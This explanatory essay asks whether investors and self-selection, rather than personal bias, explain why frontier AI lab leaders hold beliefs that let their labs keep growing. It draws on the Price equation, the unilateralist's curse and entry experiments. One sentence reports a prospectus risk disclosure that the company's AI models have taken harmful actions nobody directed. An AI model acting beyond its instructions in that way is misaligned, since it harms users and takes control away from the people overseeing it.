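# Selection by investors and markets for AI leaders with growth-compatible beliefs

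## The claim and the beliefs it is about

The people who run frontier AI labs (companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time) mostly hold beliefs that let the labs keep growing. They expect more computing power to produce better models, and they think their own company is right to build them. Quite a few also warn that the technology could kill everyone. A common psychological explanation is that money and status bias each leader's judgment. A selection explanation is that the pattern comes from who enters the group, whom investors fund, whose company survives and who stays, which doesn't require anyone to have changed their mind. If funders and competition favor people who already thought that building was right, the pattern could arise even if every leader reasoned honestly.

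The idea is older than the AI industry, and a well-known short version of it concerns journalists. In February 1996 the linguist and political critic Noam Chomsky told the British journalist Andrew Marr, in an interview for the BBC programme *The Big Idea*, that the press in free countries keeps within narrow limits although no censor enforces them. Marr took this to mean that people like him censored themselves. Chomsky disagreed, saying that a filter that starts in kindergarten favours obedient people, and that awkward ones drop out along the way. Marr asked how Chomsky could know what went on in a journalist's head. "I'm sure you believe everything you're saying," Chomsky replied, and added that "if you believe something different, you wouldn't be sitting where you're sitting." The exchange later spread widely on social media. In *Uncovering the ignorance of the BBC's big beasts*, published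 in the left-wing daily *Morning Star*, Sinclair uses it to argue that the BBC promotes people who sincerely think themselves unbiased.

Marr objected that he knew plenty of disputatious, difficult journalists. Chomsky conceded that the filter does not work every time, and said that some of the best reporters regard the media as a sham and get a story through when they can. It is reasonable to expect exceptions to a filter, but anyone who allows them can dismiss every counterexample, unless they say beforehand how many it would take to reject the claim.

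Chomsky and the economist Edward Herman had already made the point in *Manufacturing Consent*, first published in 1988. In a later edition, Herman and Chomsky (2008) trace most biased choices in the media to the "preselection of right-thinking people", to preconceptions that journalists have absorbed, and to the way staff adapt to owners, markets and political power. Preselection concerns who gets the job. The other two are changes within a person, so they belong to an individual explanation, which covers how each member of the group came to believe what they believe. Chomsky mixed the two kinds of explanation again in the interview, when he said that journalists have a flattering picture of their trade driven into their heads. The difference didn't matter for his purposes, since either process produces a tame press, but it does matter when judging whether AI leaders have deceived themselves.

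Applied to AI leaders, and with selection kept apart from the rest, the claim needs four premises:

1. People who might lead a frontier lab differ in what they believe about AI before they get the chance to lead one.
2. Those beliefs mostly persist, so that a leader still thinks, years later, roughly what they thought at the start.
3. Funders, boards and competition, along with people's own decisions to go in or stay out, favour some of these beliefs over others.
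4. The people whom this process favours hold their beliefs sincerely.

If people's beliefs vary and persist, and investors and markets favour people with growth-compatible beliefs, that is enough to make those beliefs more common among AI leaders. The same selection would work on people who only professed the beliefs, but the claim assumes that leaders are sincere, which distinguishes it from the cruder claim that they say whatever raises money. The persistence of beliefs distinguishes it from motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes steer their conclusions, usually without their noticing. Investors don't have to ask about beliefs for this selection to happen, because an investor who only meets people seeking billions of dollars to train a model will never meet those who think nobody should train it.

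*Making Sense of the Death Race* makes a version of this claim about AI. It is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The supplement contends that people who truly understood the threat did not start AI companies, and that those who did start them had found some way to convince themselves that all would be well. The first half of that claim describes self-selection, in which people sort themselves into or out of a role by what they already believe. The second half describes self-persuasion, the rival explanation. The claim also risks circularity, because founding a lab can be treated as proof that the founder had not "truly understood" the threat. Testing it requires evidence of people's beliefs that is independent of what they went on to found.

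### Why the labs depend on outside capital

Funders can favour one sort of leader over another only if the labs need their money. A private company usually raises money in funding rounds, by selling new shares to a limited number of investors at an agreed price, which implies a value for the whole company. In a public listing, or initial public offering (IPO), it sells shares to anyone who wants them, and the shares then trade on an exchange. It must first publish a prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains the prospectus and the company's accounts.

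Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal, it raised $81.3 billion from the offering, the largest on record, and $107.3 billion including a private sale to six technology companies. At the end of September it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, slightly less than the $69.8 billion due.

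Other reports give different totals. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion, about half of it payable through 2030. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report on an earlier confidential draft, gives at least $518 billion with six partners. About 80 per cent of that sum is either non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes that such estimates draw on different filings and sometimes add possible spending to firm obligations. The exact figure matters little here, since every total is several times the cash the company held.

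AI labs need investors' money mainly to develop their next models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against $16.3 billion of revenue. At least 66 per cent of its computing bill went on training, research and internal use. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer who covers the AI labs weekly, adds that the company has raised $141 billion in its history and still has most of it. A lab content to sell its present models might therefore do without investors, at least until a rival's better model took its customers. But Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's five largest computing deals at about $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualised second-quarter revenue. The company would still owe a good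 part of that if its leader came to doubt the whole enterprise.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is in a similar position with larger losses. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company raised its computing plan by more than $250 billion between two investor presentations five months apart, and projects that it will burn $278 billion in cash. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that it has delayed its own listing until then. *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (Exame, 2026), a Brazilian report based on the *Financial Times*, describes investor resistance to a funding round that OpenAI had still not closed on 1 December, after cutting its target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion and its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The report gives financial reasons,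 chiefly a quarterly operating loss of about $13.5 billion against Anthropic's $567 million. It doesn't mention any investor objecting to the beliefs of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The episode therefore shows that investors can withhold money, as a selection explanation requires, but not whether they do so because of a leader's beliefs.

Investors' power to select leaders is greatest before they invest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two control shares, which carry votes out of proportion to any economic stake. One gives the company's seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, and the other lets a trust without a financial interest choose most of the board. Investors who dislike the founders' views can decline to buy shares, but they cannot vote the founders out after buying.

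### Five beliefs

Discussions of what AI leaders believe usually lump together several separate propositions. At least five of these help keep a lab growing, and they allow different actions.

| Belief | What it permits | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling works: more computing power, data and money will go on producing better models | Signing computing contracts that run for a decade | Saving the money because progress is about to stall |
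| The benefits outweigh the risks | Taking a real chance of disaster for a large enough gain | Staying out of the field because of the risk alone |
| The builders can manage the risks | Training the next model while safety work goes on beside it | Carrying on after tests show that the risks are out of hand |
| Others will build it anyway, so careful people should lead | Building at almost any level of danger | Dropping out, or falling far behind |
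| Slowing makes sense only if all slow together | Campaigning for treaties, laws and common limits | Slowing down alone |

Belief in scaling concerns a purely factual question, separate from whether better models would be good. The most frightened critics tend to share it, since they would have little to fear from models that were about to stop improving. Anthropic's version, in the draft that Reuters saw, is that demand for advanced AI will exceed supply and that computing power will be the limit.

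Of the five beliefs, the belief that builders can manage the risks is the most exposed to contrary evidence. A leader who trains models on that basis has in effect accepted that she should stop if the evidence shows the risks are unmanageable. The belief about rivals includes no such condition. Suppose a founder puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent if others lead and at 15 per cent if her own lab leads (the figures are invented). By her own estimates she should build, although she might never have started the technology in a world without rivals. She should still build if both figures were fifty points higher, because only the difference between them matters. This reasoning is weak if the 15 per cent leaves out how her entry affects other labs. If adding another well-funded lab speeds up the race, she may increase the danger she meant to reduce.

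This belief also has two parts that people seldom separate. The first is a forecast that others will build AI. The second is a claim that a careful builder makes the outcome better. This claim assumes that the risks are somewhat manageable, since it hardly matters who builds AI first if no one can control it.

The belief that slowing makes sense only if everyone slows together rules out the main alternative for someone who already has a reason to build AI, though it doesn't supply that reason. A leader can hold it while strongly wanting a slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to pace itself. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, published the following month, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. He also reads it as saying that the core of Anthropic's business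 plan is to use AI to speed up the making of better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The last two beliefs in the table therefore both appear in a document that offers shares for sale.

A growth-compatible belief is one that a leader can act on sincerely while still raising capital and training more capable models. Strictly, the definition applies to sets of beliefs. A qualifying set must include confidence in scaling and a reason to act on it, either that the benefits outweigh the risks or that others will build anyway. Two sets do not qualify. One is held by people who think scaling is a dead end, though they may be optimistic about AI. The other is held by people who think that scaling works, that nobody can manage what it produces, and that their own refusal would do some good. The term therefore excludes some optimists and includes many pessimists.

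### Hard cases

Amodei is one of those pessimists, by most people's standards. If Anyone Builds It quotes him putting the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent, and compares this with bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once gave a range of 5 to 50 per cent for human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI. The comparison with bridges is a fair criticism of going ahead at such odds, though someone who believes that rivals will build the technology regardless has an answer of sorts. These beliefs count as growth-compatible whether or not that answer is good, because a person can act on them and still raise money.

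Leaders at the other end see little to worry about. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical", and Jensen Huang told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that the technology had never worried him. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a late 2024 essay, collects these and similar remarks. Huang ran a chipmaker rather than a frontier lab, and NVIDIA has since announced his resignation as chief executive. These leaders also hold growth-compatible beliefs, but they hardly need the arguments about rivals or joint slowing because they see little reason to slow down.

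The definition covers both Amodei and Zuckerberg, and it excludes no sitting chief executive who is sincere. Anyone who raises capital and trains larger models in good conscience holds growth-compatible beliefs by definition, so finding that lab leaders hold them adds no information. The empirical questions are whether there were able people with other beliefs who might have led a lab, what happened to them, and whether the current leaders already held their beliefs before they got the job.

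Elon Musk is awkward on exactly this point. He had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he now runs the AI company xAI. In June 2025, in remarks that If Anyone Builds It reproduces, he explained that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots for fear of making the Terminator films real, until he concluded that it was happening with or without him. One could watch or take part, and "I'd rather be a participant." He thought the result would most likely be good, and had more or less reconciled himself to the chance that it would not, since he would at least like to be alive to see it. This is the belief about rivals with its second part missing. Musk gives the forecast that others will build, but where one expects the claim that a careful builder improves matters he puts a preference for being there. The belief passes the test of growth-compatibility easily. As evidence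 for selection his case is weak, because by his own account he changed his mind, which is what the persistence premise says leaders mostly do not do. (The account is also a little generous to him, as he had helped to found OpenAI ten years earlier.)

A few people reach the same conclusion from different values. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly told Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win, and called him a "specieist" for objecting. On that view, even human extinction need not be a decisive objection, and the benefits can outweigh the risks however likely extinction is.

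Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, decided to leave. One of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, he had worked at Google for a decade when he left in May 2023, at 75, so that he could talk about the dangers without having to consider the company. He expected the models to improve, and their progress alarmed him. He even shared the forecast about rivals, and said he consoled himself with the thought that someone else would have done his work if he had not. But he no longer had a reason to take part. His case fits the definition only loosely, since he was a senior researcher who never had to raise the capital. It does show how a belief can persist in a group even when some members change their minds, because those members leave and the people who remain look as if nobody had ever wavered.

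### Evidence of sincerity, and the charge of marketing

All this assumes that leaders mean what they say, which nobody can check directly. Their private statements are some evidence. Obsolete quotes an employee of one of the leading labs who had discussed extinction risk privately with "basically everyone relevant" and thought the concern was usually genuine, but this is a single unnamed insider who may be loyal to colleagues. Letters and messages that a court forces people to disclose are better evidence, because the writers did not expect the public to read them. A prospectus is stronger evidence than the insider's account but weaker than those letters and messages. The first risk listed in Anthropic's is that its models have taken harmful actions which nobody directed, and this is some evidence of real concern because the company is legally liable for false statements in the document.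 But Mint counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages, and companies list risks partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, whether or not their founders worry about them.

Actions that require a sacrifice are harder to fake, but different actions are evidence for different beliefs. Delaying a finished model suggests real fear of it. Agreeing to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power suggests real confidence in scaling, though it would be stronger evidence if the signatory were paying with their own money. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Mint notes that the pledges are not binding, so they will become evidence as the founders keep them.

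Statements people made before they had a stake are another source of evidence. Altman wrote in February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI was formally founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Obsolete argues that statements that old are probably close to what the founders really thought. If Anyone Builds It suggests instead that a talented executive in 2015 could win attention and some tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a world-ending problem in front of funders who believed it more sincerely. It gives no evidence that any particular person did this. If it is right, though, the first funders were selecting for alarm, or the appearance of it, and a selection explanation would have to allow that what funders favour changed as investment grew into the billions.

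*If Anyone Builds It* also doubts that "sincere" is a simple yes or no, because what people say, what they tell themselves and what they actually expect to happen can differ. Someone may accept an argument predicting extinction without ever picturing their own family dead. That seems true of most people and most large dangers. The belief that matters for a selection explanation is the one a person acts on when deciding whether to found, fund or leave a lab.

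Some critics think the warnings are marketing rather than sincere beliefs. They argue that saying a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful, and that talk of distant dangers draws regulators away from present harms and defects. Obsolete, which describes this view in order to rebut it, notes that it began among critics on the left and that the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance later adopted versions of it. The critics have good reason to be distrustful, since the people who warn most loudly about AI are also the ones building it fastest.

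The reply to the claim that talk of extinction sells AI is that leaders of the richest technology companies have mostly avoided such talk. Obsolete reviewed the public record in late 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and found that Musk was the only sitting leader of one of those firms who said plainly that AI threatened human existence. Zuckerberg had invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 in the hope that he would tone down his warnings. Altman and Amodei also became more optimistic in public while their companies grew and took in more money. Altman said in late 2023 that he did not think everyone would go extinct, and he left extinction out of a long post on the future of AI in September 2024. A month later, Amodei published an essay on the good that AI could do.

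Part of this reply is weaker than it looks, because a chipmaker, an advertising company and a lab that sells access to its best model have different things to gain from fear. We can therefore infer little about OpenAI's motives from Nvidia's silence. A reader of the Obsolete essay made roughly this point in a comment under it. The change of tone also complicates the selection explanation. Obsolete attributes it mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allows that the two men's views may have changed. If only their emphasis changed, the persistence premise survives but they seem less sincere, whereas a change in their beliefs would have the opposite effects.

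Anthropic's prospectus is a better test, because it was addressed to investors, the people the warnings are supposed to impress. Mowshowitz found that it mentioned extinction briefly and in the passive voice, and played down the danger considerably. Investors therefore seem not to have been the audience for the warnings. Recruits, customers and legislators might still be, and a warning can be both sincere and good for business. Warnings from serving chief executives do tend to end with a reason for the speaker's own company to carry on.

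## How a group's beliefs can shift when no one in it is biased

Suppose that every child in a classroom reads at third-grade level. In his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober noted two ways to explain this. One is to describe how each child learned to read that well. The other is to say that the school let only third-grade readers into the room. The admission rule explains why the room has no weaker readers, but not how any of the children learned to read. They would read just as well if a different rule had placed them elsewhere.

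Investors and boards may select AI leaders for their beliefs, much as the school selected children through its admission rule. If so, the beliefs common at the top of the industry are good evidence of how leaders are chosen, but much weaker evidence of how the job changes what people believe.

### What selection can explain about one person

Sober concluded that selection explains why a group has its mix of traits, but never why a particular member has a particular trait. Philosophers call this the Negative View. In *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, Witteveen (2019) starts his defense of it with the example of Rose, who only chooses blue-eyed partners. Her preference explains why all her partners have had blue eyes, but not why Thom, her current partner, has them, because his eyes were blue before she met him and would still be blue if she preferred brown.

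The philosopher Karen Neander objected that natural selection differs from choices like Rose's because it works through reproduction, and so affects which animals are born and what they inherit. Rose only picks among people who already exist. Neander and later critics argued that if selection had favoured a different trait, a given animal might have had a different parent and inherited that trait instead, so selection does help to explain why the animal is as it is. Neander thought this was true only where selection had built up a compound trait over many generations.

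Sober's defenders reply that an animal with a different parent would be a different animal. Witteveen adds that even if it could be the same animal, the critics would have to show that a change in selection could cause it to be born to another parent, and he thinks nobody has shown this. Another critic, Bence Nanay, argued that when resources are scarce, a mother with the trait may live to breed only because her brother, who lacked it, died, so his death helps to explain why her offspring has it. But if the mother had died young, her offspring would never have existed, with or without the trait.

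This dispute is about the role of reproduction, so it has little bearing on the choice of AI leaders, all of whom existed before anybody funded them. Even Neander's side accepts Sober's conclusion about cases like Rose's. Dario Amodei, for example, builds AI although he thinks it could end in catastrophe. Selection could explain why someone with that view runs a frontier lab, but not why Amodei holds it. If every investor had turned him down, he would presumably hold much the same views in a less prominent job. To explain his views, one would have to look at what he had read and seen, whom he had worked with, and possibly what he wanted to be true.

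"Why does the head of Anthropic believe this?" can mean either why someone with this belief has the job or why that particular person came to believe it. Selection explains only the first. A selection explanation could therefore be entirely right about AI leaders as a group without showing whether any one of them has deceived himself.

Tim Lewens, another philosopher of biology, described a case that complicates the division. A trait develops normally in an animal only if enough of its neighbours have it too, and selection keeps up the number of those neighbours. Selection is then part of why this animal developed the trait. Witteveen classes this as a developmental explanation with selection as one ingredient, and so thinks the Negative View survives. Something similar could easily happen in AI. A young researcher joins a lab where investors' choices have filled the senior posts with people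 who think that building AI is right, and after two years of talking with them she agrees. Her change of mind calls for an individual explanation, but it might not have happened if investors' choices had put different people in those posts.

### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that keeps separate accounts of selection and of change within individuals. In words, the change in a group's average equals a selection term plus a change term. In symbols:

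Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Let z be 1 for a person who holds the belief and 0 for a person who doesn't, so the average z̄ is the share of holders. Let w be 1 if investors fund the person and 0 if they don't, so w̄ is the share of people funded. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when investors fund holders more often than others. Δz is the change in a person's own belief over the round, and E is the average over everyone who was there at the start. The selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, is the change in the share of holders that would occur if nobody changed their mind. The change term, E(wΔz)/w̄, is the contribution from people changing their minds, and it includes only funded people because w is 0 for everyone else.

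Three of the four premises of the selection explanation correspond to parts of the equation. The covariance is zero unless people differ in what they believe, and it is positive only if funding favours those who hold the belief. If beliefs persist, the change term is close to zero. The fourth premise, sincerity, has no counterpart, because the arithmetic is the same for people who only pretend to hold the belief.

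In an invented example, 30 of 100 would-be founders hold a growth-compatible belief. In each round investors fund 50 per cent of the holders and 30 per cent of the rest, and nobody changes their mind. The first round leaves 15 holders and 21 others. The covariance is the share of the original hundred who both hold the belief and get funded, 0.15, minus the product of the share funded and the share who hold the belief, 0.36 × 0.30. The result is 0.042, and dividing it by 0.36 gives the rise in the holders' share, just under 12 percentage points.

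| Stage | Holders left | Others left | Holders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| After round 1 | 15 | 21 | 42% |
| After round 2 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 54% |
| After round 3 | 3.75 | 1.89 | 66% |

The fractions of a person are averages over many runs. Each round multiplies the ratio of holders to others by five-thirds, so a fourth round would bring the holders' share to 77 per cent. A slight preference has much less effect. If investors funded 40 per cent of holders and 38 per cent of the rest, three rounds would raise the holders' share only from 30 to 33 per cent.

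In this example, the number of founders who hold the belief falls from 30 to about four. Their share rises only because the others drop out faster, and the belief never spreads to anyone. By contrast, a biological trait that helps its bearers reproduce can start in one or a few individuals and spread through a population, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains. Someone who met only the last five or six founders would find that most of them agreed, and might well look for whatever had persuaded them.

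The investors need not care about the belief either. Suppose three-quarters of the holders have worked on large models, compared with a quarter of the others, and investors look only at this experience. They fund 60 per cent of people with it and 20 per cent of people without it. The first round therefore funds 50 per cent of holders and 30 per cent of the rest, so the holders' share again rises from 30 to 42 per cent. Later rounds add less than in the table because the first has already removed most of the people without the experience. The share reaches 50 per cent after the second round and 54 per cent after the third. A positive covariance therefore means that holders are funded at a higher rate, but it doesn't establish what the investors were looking for.

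The equation also shows why a count of leaders' present beliefs cannot distinguish selection from persuasion. If investors instead fund 36 per cent of holders and non-holders alike, about 11 holders and 25 others receive funding. If one in six of those others then adopts the belief, the result is again 15 holders among 36 funded founders, but this time persuasion has produced the whole change. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the funded founders believed before the round.

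Selection has less effect if people's beliefs drift. Suppose that after each round a fifth of the remaining holders lose the belief, perhaps because of what they have seen their own models do. The share then rises from 30 per cent to 33, 36 and 39, but never exceeds half, however many rounds follow. If two-fifths lose it each time, the share falls to 25 per cent in the first round, even though investors favour the belief as strongly as before. The selection explanation still holds if there are a few conversions like Elon Musk's, but it fails if they are common.

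Selection also fails at the funding stage if the candidates don't differ. If all 100 founders hold the belief, the share stays at 100 per cent however strongly investors favour it. If 95 hold it, a round of funding at the same rates raises the share by only two points, to 97 per cent. Real pitch meetings might be similar, because people who oppose building superhuman AI seldom attend them. In that case, most of the selection happens before investors choose anyone, when people decide whether to seek funding.

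### Going in by honest mistake

Self-selection can fill a field with people who are wrong about it, even if everyone deciding whether to join is unselfish and unbiased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show this with a simple model in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several people can each start a project that would affect everyone, and each wants to start it only if its value to the world is positive. Nobody knows the true value, so each person estimates it, with a random error that is as likely to be negative as positive.

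Suppose the true value is −1, so the project does harm, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A given person thinks the project worthwhile only if their error exceeds +1, which has a probability p of about 16 per cent. If N people estimate independently, the chance that at least one of them thinks it worthwhile is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about half for four people and about 82 per cent for ten.

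The ten people are well informed as a group, since the average of their estimates would be negative more than 99 times in 100. But when any one of them can go ahead alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which for ten people is about +0.5 on average. The same thing happens at auctions, where the bidder who most overrates an object tends to win it and pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse.

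So a founder can be the wrong person to trust without having reasoned badly. Being selected can count against a leader's belief even though, as the Negative View holds, selection didn't cause it. The fact that this person was the one who went ahead is evidence that their estimate was on the high side. Bostrom and colleagues say that fully rational people would allow for this by asking what the project was probably worth given that everyone else had looked at it and declined. In a version of the model where projects are as often good as bad, two people should each hold back unless their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four people unless it exceeds 1. With the threshold of 1, the chance that one of the four starts the project worth −1 falls from about a half to 9 per cent.

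This somewhat complicates the premise that no one in the group is biased. A founder who never asks why so many able colleagues declined has overlooked relevant evidence, though not necessarily out of greed or vanity. Many thoughtful people have never heard of correcting for this, and doing so requires knowing roughly how many others considered the project.

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat comes close to the model in some ways. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and make a powerful bomb. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on such a weapon, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he had concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb. He had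 started because of a belief about rivals and, unlike most of the people around him, he stopped when he no longer held it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether he did harm.

The model fits AI labs imperfectly. It assumes that people's errors are independent, but potential lab founders read the same papers and often know each other. If all ten made exactly the same error, the chance of a mistaken start would drop back to 16 per cent. The model also assumes that the project is worth the same whoever undertakes it, which founders who think careful people should lead would deny. And nobody can start a frontier lab alone, because at least one investor has to be optimistic enough to fund it, though having many investors to ask weakens this check.

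The race between labs probably makes the problem worse than it is in the model, which ends once one mistaken person starts the project. In AI, after one founder has gone ahead, others who thought the project harmful have a new reason to join, because it is now happening without them. A single honest error could therefore bring in several people who had judged the original question correctly.

None of this shows that building AI has negative value. If the value is positive, it helps to have many people who could start, because somebody will do it even if most are too timid. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their remedy, a rule against acting alone. The objection applies to the rule and to the assumption that acting alone usually does harm. It does not affect the claim that people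 who start things think more highly of them, on average, than their equally informed peers do.

The economist Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, argues that rational people who start from different prior beliefs will tend to be too optimistic about whatever they choose to do. Suppose two researchers can each found a lab or stay at a university, and each option actually has a 50 per cent chance of success. Anna estimates the chances at 65 per cent for the lab and 35 per cent for the university, while Ben estimates them at 35 and 65. Their estimates for each option average to the correct 50 per cent. But Anna founds the lab and Ben stays at the university, so both overrate the option they chose by 15 points, and each thinks the other has chosen badly.

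According to Van den Steen, the same mechanism makes people credit their successes to their own choices, blame failures on outside causes, and overestimate how precise their estimates are. It also makes them disproportionately likely to expect to outperform others. If these habits can arise without self-flattery, then a lab leader's overconfidence or quickness to claim credit is weak evidence of motivated reasoning, even though observers usually take such habits as signs of self-flattery.

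How reassuring this is depends on whether Anna and Ben can rationally keep disagreeing. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who share priors, and who have common knowledge of each other's conclusions and rationality, must agree. Van den Steen avoids this result by letting the priors differ. Even if priors differ, one can still think that a founder who knows that well-informed critics expect extinction should move somewhat towards their view.

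### Evidence on who goes in

In 1999 the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published an experiment on self-selection into a market. Players start each round with $10 and decide whether to enter a market that has room for two, four, six or eight of them. Successful entrants share $50, with the best-ranked taking most, and entrants who rank too low lose their $10, so five surplus entrants wipe out the group's total gain. Ranks are random in half the rounds and depend on skill at puzzles or a quiz in the other half. Players also forecast how many others will enter, which helps distinguish people who underestimate the number of competitors from people who expect to outrank them.

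More people entered when the ranks depended on skill. Entry was highest in the sessions whose invitations had said that skill would count, which suggests that the volunteers thought well of their own ability and forgot that the other volunteers did too. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. It is a failure to make the kind of correction that Bostrom and colleagues recommend, so the experiment is evidence of self-selection combined with a mistake, rather than of self-selection among people who reason perfectly.

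The result has not held up well. Only two of the eight original sessions included women. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women, and found only very weak evidence of extra entry when ranks depended on skill. Self-selection reduced entry in their version because the women who had volunteered for a test of skill entered less often than the men. This was reasonable, since the women did worse on the quiz, which covered sport and current events. In a further experiment, the task was adding up numbers, which men and women did equally well, and self-selection made no difference to entry. The mostly male original is arguably a closer match for the people who run AI labs, but an effect that depends on the choice of quiz is a poor basis for claims about who founds companies.

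How hard a market looks also affects who enters it. *Overconfidence*, a chapter from an online text on behavioural economics, describes a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered industries that looked easy and too few entered ones that looked hard. Training a frontier model looks very hard. If the finding carries over, most people capable of leading a lab would underrate their chances and stay out. Those who did enter could then be unusually confident for that group, even though the group as a whole was too modest.

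Evidence from outside the laboratory is more recent but less direct. Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)*, compare 50 countries and find more entrepreneurship where more people say they have the ability to start a business. The coefficient is 0.561, with a standard error of 0.120, and this measure accounts for about 31 per cent of the differences in entrepreneurship between countries. The coefficient stays almost as large when they add three other survey questions, including whether people know someone who recently started a business, while the other three coefficients fall to nearly zero. Willingness to take risks and fear of failure show no clear relation to entrepreneurship.

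These figures suggest that self-confidence matters more than a taste for gambling. But they are correlations between countries, so they can't show that the confident people within any country are the ones who start firms. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who have run a small business, or live among many, may have good reason to think they could start one.

Howes and colleagues also say that their theory is not about entry. In their model, everyone starts out identical and overestimates their own project's prospects. Each person searches for a good idea, keeps the best one found so far, and gives up when the current attempt falls too far below it. Optimists tolerate a bigger fall, so they search longer and end up with better discoveries, even though their prospects were no better. The gains go disproportionately to people who were already doing well, which makes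 outcomes more unequal.

Because everyone in a given economy is equally optimistic, the model contains no selection by belief. If people differed in optimism, the pessimists would give up first, and after some years the people still searching would be more optimistic, on average, than the group that started. Some of them would have excellent results from their search and would be hard to convince that their optimism had been unfounded. Self-selection can therefore continue long after people have entered a field.

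An older estimate for AI concerns forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and that those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can. "Optimistic" here means expecting human-level AI early, whether or not one expects it to go well. The evidence comes from published predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The median person working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. AI researchers also gave earlier dates than people outside AI, though AI Impacts thinks this comparison is less clear because the samples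 are small and hard to classify.

The samples are small. The statements made since 2000 include 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit on the selection effect, because other causes probably account for part of them. People who work on AGI may know something that others don't. They may also have persuaded themselves, after choosing the field, that AGI would come early, which would explain the gap by individual bias rather than selection.

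Even if selection produced the whole two-decade difference in forecasts, it would explain only part of what the labs' leaders believe. Expecting AGI early goes naturally with confidence in scaling, but Eliezer Yudkowsky shares much of that confidence and wants the labs to stop. Selecting people by their forecasts could therefore bring both builders and their strong critics into the field.

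## Whether investors choose founders for what they believe

Investors might come to fund founders with growth-compatible beliefs in either of two ways. They might want a founder who believes in the project, because belief makes people better at running a company. Or they might look only for ability and results, and get the belief along with them, like the investors in the earlier example who asked only about experience with large models. Both would produce much the same beliefs among AI leaders, but investors who care only about ability would also fund an able founder who has doubts.

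### Why an investor might want a believer

A start-up has to persuade engineers to leave safe jobs and customers to rely on a company that may not last. A founder who believes the pitch will probably give it better and for longer. Murnieks, Cardon and colleagues cite research linking founders' passion to persistence and to enthusiasm that spreads to others. Cardon, Mitteness and Sudek (2016) add that passion indicates how much time and effort a founder is willing to put in.

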